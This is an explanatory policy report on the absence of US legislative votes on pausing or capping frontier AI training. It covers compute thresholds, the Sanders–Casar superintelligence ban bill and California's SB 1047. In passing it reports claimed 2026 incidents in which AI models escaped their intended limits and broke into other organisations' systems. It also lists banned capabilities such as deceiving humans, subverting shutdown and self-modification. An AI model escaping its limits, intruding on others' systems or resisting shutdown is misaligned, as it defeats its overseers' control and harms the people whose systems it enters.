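# The absence of US legislative votes on pausing or capping frontier AI training

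## What would count as a vote to pause or cap frontier AI training?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Developers train such models by running a learning program on thousands of specialised chips, often for weeks or months. Some people want the law to stop or limit that work. In 2023, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories would not, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. State legislatures have since voted, often by wide margins, for laws that make developers disclose safety plans and report incidents. As far as the public record up to November 2026 shows, no US legislature has voted on halting frontier training, on limiting the computing power used for it, or on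 suspending it until an authority grants a licence. That claim depends on what counts as such a vote, which is partly a technical question and partly a parliamentary one.

### Training runs and training compute

A model is a very large set of numbers (its parameters) in a fixed arrangement (its architecture). In a training run, a computer feeds data through the model, measures the error in the output, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats the cycle an enormous number of times. Developers usually start with pre-training, one long run on general data. They then do shorter rounds of post-training, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples. Deployment, the release of the finished model to users, is a separate, later step.

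Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed during training. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) warn against confusing this total with a chip's speed. They give the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week.

In Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give two ways to estimate the total number of operations used in training. The first, based on the model's design, counts two operations for each connection in the model, then multiplies by three (because working out the corrections takes roughly twice as much computation as producing the output), by the number of training examples and by the number of passes through them. On this formula, a model with a trillion connections that reads 17 trillion words or word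 fragments once needs about 10^26 operations. The second, based on the hardware, multiplies training time by the number of chips, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they reach in practice.

Take a developer with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilisation:

- Speed of the whole cluster: 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second.
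- Time to 10^25 operations: 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days.
- Time to 10^26 operations: 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

These inputs are realistic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, estimates that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take around a week to perform 10^22 operations, or roughly 10^15 operations a second per chip. Epoch AI puts the typical utilisation of large training runs at 30–50%. Within that range, the time needed to reach 10^26 operations varies from about 23 to 39 days.

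Legislators use compute thresholds mainly because a developer can estimate a run's compute before starting it. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud provider can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets. Compute also correlates with a model's capabilities. It tracks cost as well, so a high threshold spares small firms. The treaty's drafters would have preferred to limit training by a model's capabilities, but they concede that nobody can confidently predict those before training.

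Training compute remains a crude proxy for capability. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold permits more capable models over time. The largest training runs are also growing, by about fourfold a year according to Heim and Koessler. At that rate, they would reach a threshold set at ten times the largest existing run in about twenty months. Definitions of the total also differ. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, since fine-tuning usually added only about 1%, whereas a recital of the EU's AI Act includes post-training, and the draft treaty sets a separate post-training limit of 10^23 operations.

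### Measures that restrain training, and measures that do not

A *training moratorium*, or pause, is a legal halt to training above some level, either for a set time or until some condition is met. A *compute cap* is a limit on training compute that nobody may exceed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes caps on total operations from caps on hardware capacity, and a vote on either kind would count. A *licensing halt* forbids training or release until an authority approves it. It restrains training only if approval is required before training starts, and much of the American debate about approval concerns release.

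A *deployment gate* can keep a finished model off the market but leaves the developer free to train it. Audits bring in an outside examiner. A *transparency rule* requires the developer to publish safety plans, report incidents or disclose test results, but gives no one the power to stop training or release. The clauses in this table are illustrative and do not come from actual bills.

| Measure | Model clause | Restrains training? |
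|---|---|---|
| Training moratorium | "No person may train a model with more than 10^25 operations before 1 January 2029." | Yes |
| Compute cap | "No person may use more than 10^26 operations to train a model." | Yes |
| Licensing halt | "No person may begin a training run above 10^25 operations without a licence from the Department." | Yes, until the licence comes |
| Deployment gate | "No developer may release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm." | No |
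| Audit | "A developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations shall engage an independent auditor every year." | No |
| Transparency rule | "A developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations shall publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 15 days." | No |

A rough test is whether a developer that has complied with every duty in the law could begin a larger training run tomorrow. Under the last three clauses, it could. The moratorium and the cap forbid the run if it is above their limit, and the licensing halt makes the developer wait for an official's consent.

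Actual bills combine these measures. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, contains a training moratorium in the strict sense. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the House version generally covers systems whose training took at least 10^25 operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system until a new federal department was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that developers would also need a federal charter, and federal approval before each public release of an advanced model. The bill would also permanently ban systems that exceed human abilities across most tasks. That ban has no compute threshold or end date, but a vote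 on it would also be a vote on restraint because it forbids development as well as release.

Other bills are harder to classify. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, is mostly about audits, but WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) notes that it would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". Members who voted for it would be giving an official the power to halt a particular developer, rather than voting for a halt themselves. The AI Kill Switch Act, also of July 2026, would require developers to maintain the means to shut down their advanced systems, but would not order them to do so. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for government authority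 to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, which would be a control on deployment rather than training.

### Why a threshold is not a cap

Most of these texts contain a large power of ten, which is usually a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a law's duties begin. Heim and Koessler say a threshold should serve as an "initial filter" that picks out the models that deserve a closer look. Under the US executive order of 2023, a developer planning a model above 10^26 operations had to notify the government and share its safety test results. The EU's AI Act requires evaluation and incident reporting starting at 10^25. A Senate bill of 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, also starts at 10^26, and LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes a federal evaluation programme for models above that threshold.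 None of these figures caps training, so a developer that meets its duties at 10^26 can go on to train a model at 10^27.

The literature on international agreements uses "threshold" both for the level above which training is prohibited and for the level above which it is regulated. *The Closing Window* (2026), for example, sets out a regime in which states prohibit training above a "threshold", which is a cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals, distinguishes a "strict" threshold, above which the activity is illegal, from a "regulated" one, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Four of the eight proposals give figures, and their strict limits on training range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The example cluster would reach those limits after about seven hours and about 290 days respectively. Whether a threshold is a cap depends on what the proposal requires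 above it, since the same figure, 10^25, is a prohibition in one proposal and a trigger for licensing or monitoring in two others.

### Two meanings of "moratorium"

The signatories of the 2023 letter used "moratorium" to mean a halt to AI development. In Congress in 2025 and 2026, the word often meant a freeze on state AI laws, which restricts state legislatures rather than developers. Such a freeze is a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* reports a July 2025 vote to remove a ten-year freeze on state regulation, though its title could be misread as describing a vote on pausing AI.

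A House bill of September 2025 also uses "moratorium" to mean a freeze on state AI laws. Its official title, reproduced in Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), includes the phrase "temporary moratorium preempting certain State laws". Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* uses "pause" for the freeze on state rules as well. A third sense of "moratorium" arrived in March 2026 with the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a Sanders bill to stop the construction of new data centers. Anyone who searches the voting record for "AI moratorium" therefore has to check, for each result, who would have to stop doing what. Below, "training moratorium" means a halt to training, and "moratorium on state AI laws" means the freeze on states.

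### Where a legislature takes a position

Votes matter here because people use them to infer what a legislature wants. Economists call preferences inferred from choices rather than statements "revealed preferences." This kind of inference requires an actual choice, so the absence of a vote supports much weaker conclusions than a vote that defeated a proposal.

If a senator introduces a bill consisting of the moratorium clause in the table, the Senate refers it to a committee before anyone votes on it. The Standard places both versions of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act at this stage. The committee's chair then chooses which of the many referred bills get any formal attention, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains. If the chair holds a hearing, it involves testimony and questions but no vote on the bill.

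The first real vote comes at the markup, the meeting at which committee members amend the bill and decide whether to report it to the full chamber. A *committee vote* to report a training pause would count, although it would show only the position of that panel's members. It would also somewhat overstate support in the full chamber, since committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority. Even unanimous committee approval does not guarantee passage. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Utah's HB 286 of 2026, a transparency bill with a threshold of 10^26, cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the state Senate.

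A sponsor whose bill is stuck can offer the same text as a *floor amendment* to another bill. This is difficult in the US House, where amendments must normally concern the subject of the bill and the Rules Committee, which the majority's leaders generally control, tends to decide in advance which ones members may offer. The Senate has no general relevance requirement, so a senator could in principle attach a training pause to an unrelated bill. A vote on such an amendment would be about the clearest evidence available, because members would be voting only on the pause.

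A *recorded floor vote* on passage counts fully if the pause is a main part of the bill. It counts for less if the pause is one clause in a large package that members support for other reasons. According to the U.S. Senate, a roll call vote records the names on each side, while a voice vote records neither names nor tallies. If a chamber passed a pause by voice vote, the legislature would have acted, but the vote would not show which members supported the pause.

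To end Senate debate on most questions, supporters need a procedural vote called cloture, which usually requires 60 of the 100 senators. A cloture vote on a pause bill would count, although a senator may support cloture because they think the bill deserves a decision and still intend to vote against it. Much the same is true of a vote on whether to take up the bill at all.

In a *unanimous consent request*, a senator asks the chamber to take up or pass a measure without a vote, and a single objection defeats the request. The American Legion's *Roll Call Votes, Voice Votes and Unanimous Consent* points out that the objector may simply prefer a formal vote, rather than oppose the measure. A blocked request would therefore show that someone had brought a pause to the floor, but would reveal very little about the other 98 senators' positions. If nobody objected to passage, the chamber would have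 adopted the pause, again without recording individual positions.

If the president vetoes the bill, two-thirds of each chamber can still make it law. A vote on a *veto override* would count fully, whether or not it succeeded, because members would be voting on the same text again. State legislatures have broadly similar stages, with a governor in place of the president, and a vote at any of those stages would count in the same way.

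A vote on a *non-binding resolution* would not count. Simple resolutions (of one chamber) and concurrent resolutions (of both) cannot make law. One that urged developers to pause would be worth recording as evidence of support for a pause, but it would not require them to pause. A vote on a joint resolution that halted training would count, because joint resolutions can become law in the same way as bills.

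## Has any US legislature voted on a pause, a cap or a licensing halt?

Congress has not voted on a pause, a cap or a licensing halt in the records available through November 2026. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the only federal bill that would clearly halt frontier training. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that its Senate and House versions were still in committee that month. There is no sign of a vote on either.

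State legislatures and city councils also appear not to have voted on a pause, a cap or a licensing halt. This answer is provisional because it rests on the lack of any known report of such a vote, which is weaker evidence than a full search of fifty bill databases and thousands of council agendas would be. A vote in a single state committee would change the answer.

### The federal bills

Congress publishes a history of the actions taken on each bill, which shows committee and floor votes. In the 119th Congress (January 2025 to January 2027), three bills contain language that a reader might take for a halt to frontier AI.

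| Bill | What it would stop | Introduced | Furthest stage | Status as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Training above 10^25 operations until a regulator has rules in place; superintelligence permanently | September 2026 | In committee | November 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Release of models above 10^26 operations without federal testing | September 2025 | In committee | June 2026 |
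| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) | Construction of data centers | March 2026 | In committee | April 2026 |

Only the first would restrain training directly. S. 2938, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would make a model's release depend on a testing programme at the Department of Energy, but a developer could train a model above the bill's compute threshold without permission. The energy secretary could replace that threshold by rule if Congress approved, according to CongressDocket.

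According to LegisLetter, S. 2938 would also require the department to plan a permanent oversight system, including proposals for continuously monitoring the hardware and cloud services used in AI development. A later law based on that plan might cover training, but a vote for S. 2938 itself would be a vote on testing and release. LegisLetter recorded no floor debate on the bill by June 2026. A committee may have taken it up since, but that would not amount to a vote on a pause.

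Sanders's data center bill had no Senate cosponsors and had not moved since its referral to the Commerce Committee. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would not themselves halt a training run.

A second check is to start from a list of all AI bills rather than the well-known ones. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) gives the sponsors, a short description and the status of each federal AI bill up to June 2026. Many kinds of bill count as "AI legislation" without being related to a pause or cap. For example, one bill in the tracker would help copyright owners find out whether developers had trained models on their works, and another targets fraudulent online advertisements. Both were listed as "Introduced". The tracker predates the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and does not cover the states, so it can support the finding that no vote took place only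 for Congress, and only up to June 2026.

### What a search could miss

Searching the histories of AI bills can miss votes on amendments to other bills. If a senator offered a training pause as an amendment to the annual defence bill, the Senate would list the roll call under the defence bill, with a line describing the amendment, so a researcher who looked only at bills with "artificial intelligence" in the title would miss it. To rule out such a vote, a researcher would have to read the descriptions of amendment votes, which is tedious but possible because both chambers publish their roll calls.

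Committee votes are harder to check because committees publish their own markup records in varying formats, and a rejected amendment doesn't appear in the bill the committee reports. Votes on failed markup amendments are probably the congressional votes most likely to be missed. However, a recorded vote on pausing AI would have been news at any time since 2023, and the reporters who covered the Sanders bill in September 2026 mentioned no precedent.

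"Moratorium" is not the only misleading search term. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Trump has told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. Searches of federal documents for "super intelligence" will therefore increasingly return texts about AI in general. A better search phrase is "floating-point operations", the unit in which American bills usually express training compute. It should find a compute cap whatever the bill is called, but it would miss a ban that depends only on what a system can do.

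Dates in press reports can also mislead. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* dates the bill's introduction to 3 September 2026, and Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* also describes it as introduced when Sanders announced it. But the sponsors' announcement that day, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the legislation "forthcoming". The sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, when it still had no number, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A search of the Senate's records in the three weeks between would not have found it.

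The states have no common record of votes, and each legislature runs its own database with its own rules about which committee votes to publish. Commercial services collect legislation from all fifty states, so a researcher can search it by keyword but must still open each result to see whether there was a vote and what it was on. A thorough search would cover bills and resolutions from every session since the 2023 open letter, using at least the terms "superintelligence", "floating-point operations" and "pause" near "artificial intelligence".

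Such a search may find little from late 2026, because most state legislatures finish their regular sessions by early summer and the federal bill appeared in September. State versions of the bill are more likely to appear in the sessions that begin in January 2027. This reasoning does not apply to 2023 to 2025, when a legislator who had read the open letter could have filed a bill and obtained a hearing without much national coverage.

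A search is most likely to have missed a resolution urging Congress or the developers to pause, because legislatures and city councils pass many resolutions by voice vote with little press attention. A city council has no obvious power over a training run except through its control of land and buildings. A resolution of this kind would not change the answer, because it would be non-binding.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

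Sanders is an independent senator from Vermont, and his co-author, Greg Casar, is a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, so Congress had hardly anything of this kind to consider before September 2026.

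Common Dreams reports that the sponsors wanted the bill to be a top priority for Democrats if they retook Congress in the November midterms. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers and that Representative Yassamin Ansari then called for the same measures. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it under new numbers and wait for a new referral.

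The sponsors' one-page summary sets out the bill's main provisions but gives no compute threshold. That figure comes from press accounts. The exact wording matters because the bill includes prison terms, and a court would apply the text itself, including any exceptions, which summaries tend to leave out.

### How the pause would begin and end

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar set two conditions for ending the pause but no date. The new cabinet-level regulator must be "up and running" and have established clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

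The length of the pause would therefore depend on how fast the government could build a department. Congress would have to fund it, and the Senate would have to confirm its head. The department would have to hire people who understand frontier models, most of whom work for the companies it would regulate. Then it would have to write rules. Federal agencies usually do this by publishing a draft, taking comments and issuing a final version, which often takes a year or more. The Department of Homeland Security opened in early 2003, about three months after the law that created it, but it was largely a merger of existing agencies.

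This design also gives the president considerable control over how long the pause lasts. A president who disliked the pause could end it early by staffing the department quickly and approving minimal rules, while one who wanted it to last could delay nominations. Common Dreams quotes Trump as saying of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in". If he or a like-minded successor had to carry out the law, the length of the pause would depend on how precisely the text defines "clear rules".

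A permission system would replace the pause when it ended. Its requirements for a charter and for approval before release clearly amount to a licensing halt on release. Roll Call reports that developers would also have to submit "pre-development plans" to the department. The effect of this requirement on training is less clear, because a developer with a charter might be free to start a run as soon as it filed its plan. If the department could reject a plan, the bill would also contain a licensing halt on training.

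Landes calls the 10^25 figure "a hard computational ceiling", which is accurate while the pause lasts. If the department kept the figure afterwards, it would work like an ordinary compute threshold, and the bill's permanent restraint would be its bans on particular kinds of system.

### What a line at 10^25 would catch

The design-based formula for training compute (six operations per parameter in use, per word fragment), applied to the developers' published figures, gives a rough idea of which models exceed the bill's limit. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion fragments. With 405 billion parameters, that gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of the same year, on 14.8 trillion fragments. The model uses only 37 billion of its parameters at a time, which gives 3.3 × 10^24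 operations, a third of the limit.

| Activity | Operations | During the pause |
|---|---|---|
| A month's run on a cluster of 100,000 chips | 10^26 | Forbidden |
| Training a model like Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Forbidden |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 100 million word fragments | 2.4 × 10^20 | Forbidden, because the original model is above the line |
| Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Allowed |
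| Training a specialised medical model | 10^22 (assumed) | Allowed |

Leading developers do not usually publish these numbers for their newest models, but those models are almost certainly far above the limit. If the largest training runs have grown fourfold a year since Llama 3.1 405B was near the frontier, a frontier run in mid-2026 would take around 6 × 10^26 operations, sixty times the limit. Doubling or halving the limit would make no difference to the leading companies, but it would matter to the second rank of developers, whose models fall close to it on either side.

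The DeepSeek row shows a weakness in the 10^25 line. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model came close to the leading American models of its day with about a tenth of the compute Meta had used. During a pause of a year or two, developers would have a strong reason to get more out of runs just below the line, and some of what they learned would carry over to larger models. The pause would therefore slow the growth of capability less than the growth of training runs.

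The fine-tuning row is more surprising. Meta lets people download Llama 3.1 405B, so a university laboratory or a small company can adapt its own copy. Counting only the arithmetic, the job in the table would take sixteen Nvidia H100 chips about four hours at the speed assumed in the draft treaty on superintelligence. Under the bill as the press describes it, running that job would break the same law as training a new frontier model. The violation would also be hard to detect. The draft treaty avoids the problem because it has a separate limit on post-training compute, and a job this small falls far below that limit.

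A ban on modification could also block safety repairs. Developers often fix a safety fault by training the model a little further, for example to refuse a kind of request that users have learned to exploit. The bill's drafters evidently expected such work to continue, since the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. But the pause would start before the department existed. Unless the text contains an exception for that period, developers could not lawfully patch models already in use.

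Ordinary use of those models seems to fall outside the pause, which the sponsors describe as a pause on development. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke with some enthusiasm about medical breakthroughs. An announcement that all AI development in the United States would stop, which circulated widely the day the sponsors first described the bill, was wrong. Most AI research uses many orders of magnitude fewer than 10^25 operations.

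### The permanent bans

Developers would need to know which systems the ban on superintelligence covers, but its sponsors have described them in more than one way. In their summary of 3 September, a banned system is one that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. In their press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, it is one that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", with no mention of easy modification.

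The difference between these versions could determine whether the ban would already apply to an existing model. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the first summary. Axios notes that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means a system that can equal human reasoning. If Brockman is right, Astra could fall under a ban on systems that match people across a broad range of tasks, but not necessarily under a ban on systems that exceed them in most domains. Both versions are summaries, so the bill itself may not contain this difference.

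Even the narrower wording would be hard to apply. Someone would have to choose a list of domains, decide whether to compare systems with an average adult or with the best specialists, and fix what share of the list counts as "most". The second part of the definition covers systems capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. No examiner can test for that directly, so the department would have to infer it from lesser abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or working for long periods without supervision. American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not tell people clearly what it forbids, and a developer facing prison would argue that this one is too vague.

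S. 2938 uses a similar idea of superintelligence. Under that bill, the Energy Department's programme would assess systems that can operate on their own for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains and perhaps modify themselves to escape human control. Much less is at stake in this bill, and a loose definition does little harm, because officials would use it only to decide what to look for.

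The Sanders and Casar bill would also ban systems with what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The announcement of 3 September also listed subverting shutdown commands. This may be the bill's broadest provision, since it applies to systems that have not reached superhuman performance. "Deceive humans" is very broad, because a language model that can play a bluffing game or write a convincing phishing email has that capacity in some sense. Depending on the text, the ban could therefore cover models that have been on sale for years. A narrower test, such as whether a model misleads its operators about its own actions, would fit the sponsors' stated worry better.

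The bill also targets AI that builds AI. Casar said on a press call that it addresses "recursive self-improvement", which Common Dreams explains as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. In the press release, he spoke of AI developing new AI "instead of humans". Both phrases describe full automation. At the other extreme, a programmer accepts a few lines of code from a model while working on its successor. In intermediate cases, a model designs and runs experiments and a person approves the results. The sponsors say that AI can already automate research that leads to smarter AI. Whether the bill forbids the intermediate cases would matter more to a developer's daily work than the definition of superintelligence.

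### Penalties and foreign policy

Individuals who violated or tried to evade the pause or the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently stops it from doing business. In their summary, the sponsors themselves compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, though Landes suggests attributing that comparison to reporters.

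Such penalties suit a company that knowingly builds a forbidden system, but they are too harsh for minor cases. If the text has no lesser sanction, a prosecutor who found a start-up fine-tuning a downloaded model would have to choose between dissolving the company and doing nothing. A law with only extreme penalties often goes unenforced against small offenders, and small offences would be the most common ones here.

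The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built. For a model, this would mean erasing every copy of its parameters, which is simple if they are only on one company's machines but nearly impossible once people have downloaded them.

The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies, and use measures such as export controls to keep anyone else from developing it. The new department would work with the State Department on the agreements. The domestic pause would take effect even if no other country had agreed to anything.

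### Objections, and what the sponsors reply

Competition with China is the most politically influential objection. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The sponsors answer that their bill seeks such an agreement. Sanders urged Trump to negotiate limits with President Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week.

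Their answer addresses the goal but not the order of events. American developers would stop at once, while negotiations might take years or fail. The harm to the American position would depend on the length of the pause and the size of the US lead when it began. If Trump is right about the size of that lead, a pause of some months would use up only part of it, so his claim weakens the case against a short pause. It does much less to weaken the case against this pause, which has no end date. Export controls might slow Chinese developers, but would not stop them from training on chips that China already had or could make.

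Some critics accept a pause but reject the rest. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he writes that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for a number of years, until people have better ideas about regulation and about making AI systems do what their makers intend. He objects to a permanent ban that one country imposes alone. He wrote this on 3 September, working from the broader of the two definitions.

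"Permanent" is a little misleading legally, since a later Congress could repeal the ban, as Landes points out. In practice repeal would be slow, and the bill would shift the burden of finding majorities to those who wanted to build superintelligence, as its sponsors plainly intend. Marcus's position shows that the pause and the ban could attract different supporters, and that a legislator who voted against the whole bill might have voted for half of it.

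Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with pushing Congress to act but did not endorse the ban, and called for "a more measured approach". Earlier that month he had argued for an enforceable and verifiable agreement between Trump and Xi. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which also falls well short of a halt.

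The sponsors answer those who would rather rely on the companies by arguing that the companies have already accepted the principle. The sponsors' announcement quotes Meta and OpenAI as saying in 2025 that they would stop development if they could no longer operate their technology safely, and Anthropic as promising in 2023 to pause scaling its models or delay their release in similar circumstances. It also cites incidents in the summer of 2026 in which models from all three companies escaped their intended limits and broke into other organisations' systems. The sponsors contend that the companies took no meaningful steps to keep their word, and present the bill as a way of holding them to it. Casar added that letting firms set limits according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

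The quotations support a conditional duty to stop, but they do not by themselves support the bill's requirement that every developer above the threshold stop at once, including one that has had no such incident. The case for that requirement has to rest on the danger being general, a view that has some backing from inside the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz said he was speaking for himself and that the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Sanders answered the charge of alarmism by saying he would rather be called an alarmist than be a grandfather "asleep at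 the wheel".

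## Have legislators ever voted for rules that could stop a model?

Two state legislatures, California's in 2024 and New York's in 2025, passed bills that would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. California's bill also set conditions that a developer had to meet before training began. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed that bill, and New York's legislature repealed its ban within a year as part of the deal that got the rest of its bill signed.

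### Which models SB 1047 covered

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to any "covered model", meaning one whose training used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute at average cloud prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

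The cost condition could matter as much as the compute threshold. A cluster of 100,000 chips that reaches 10^26 operations in 29 days uses about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $139 million, so the bill would apply. If the price fell below about $1.44, the same run would cost less than $100 million and the bill would no longer cover it. A state agency would have reset the compute threshold every year from 2027, but it could not have lowered the $100 million floor, which would have risen with inflation.

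### What a developer had to do before training

Most of the bill's duties applied before a developer began to train a covered model. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, send that copy to the state's Attorney General, and put senior staff in charge of following the protocol.

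Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

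SB 1047 did not require an official to approve a developer's protocol or controls, and it set no waiting period. A developer that had both ready could have started training the same day, so the bill did not halt training pending a license.

It could have delayed a developer that was not ready. If a company had begun the 29-day run without a protocol, the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop the run until the company complied. Complying might have taken weeks for a company that already had a detailed safety policy, and probably longer for a newcomer.

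The Attorney General would first have had to learn of the run. To make that easier, the bill required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and provide records on request. It defined a cluster as having a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, which is exactly the peak capacity of the 100,000-chip example.

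One phrase might have covered training as well. The protocol had to serve the developer's duty to take reasonable care "to avoid producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk. If tests halfway through a training run had shown that the model could give serious help with a biological weapon, and the developer had no plausible way to make it safe, the Attorney General could have argued that continuing the run meant producing such a model. The developer would have replied that a model on a locked server endangers nobody, and that the bill's explicit ban did not cover training. The bill never became law, so no court had to decide.

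### The shutdown clause

SB 1047 defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of the model and all copies under the developer's control. The legislature thus voted for a bill whose definition of a shutdown included stopping a training run in progress.

The bill required developers to have an off switch but let each one write its own conditions for using it. Those conditions would have been binding, because the bill required developers to carry out their protocols as written. If a company had promised to halt training whenever a model copied itself to an outside server, and then kept training after that happened, the Attorney General could have sued. If the company had promised only to "consider" a halt, the Attorney General would have had to rely on the vaguer duty of reasonable care.

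A developer could also have revised its protocol during a run, provided it published any material change within 30 days. The bill did discourage very weak protocols, because a court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could compare its protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models. That comparison would have done little to discourage loose conditions if the whole industry had written them.

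The bill also required operators of large clusters to be able to shut down any customer's training. Again, it did not list when to use this capability. The capability would have been most useful against a customer who ignored a court order, because the operator could have ended the run without the customer's help.

### The ban on release, and who could sue

SB 1047's strongest rule would have barred developers from releasing a covered model for commercial or public use if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. It would also have barred them from using such a model themselves, except for purposes "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model or to comply with the law. A company could therefore have finished and tested a dangerous model, but could not have sold it or used it to write code for its other products.

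It is less clear whether a company could have used a dangerous model to help build its successor. The exception covered training and evaluating "the covered model", which most naturally means the model itself. On that reading, a company could not have used a model that failed the test as a research assistant on the next one. The ban might then have slowed the next training run, but it did not forbid the run.

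The ban would have most affected developers that publish their models' parameters. They would have had to consider the risk from other people's copies, which they could not recall, including copies whose new owners had removed the safeguards.

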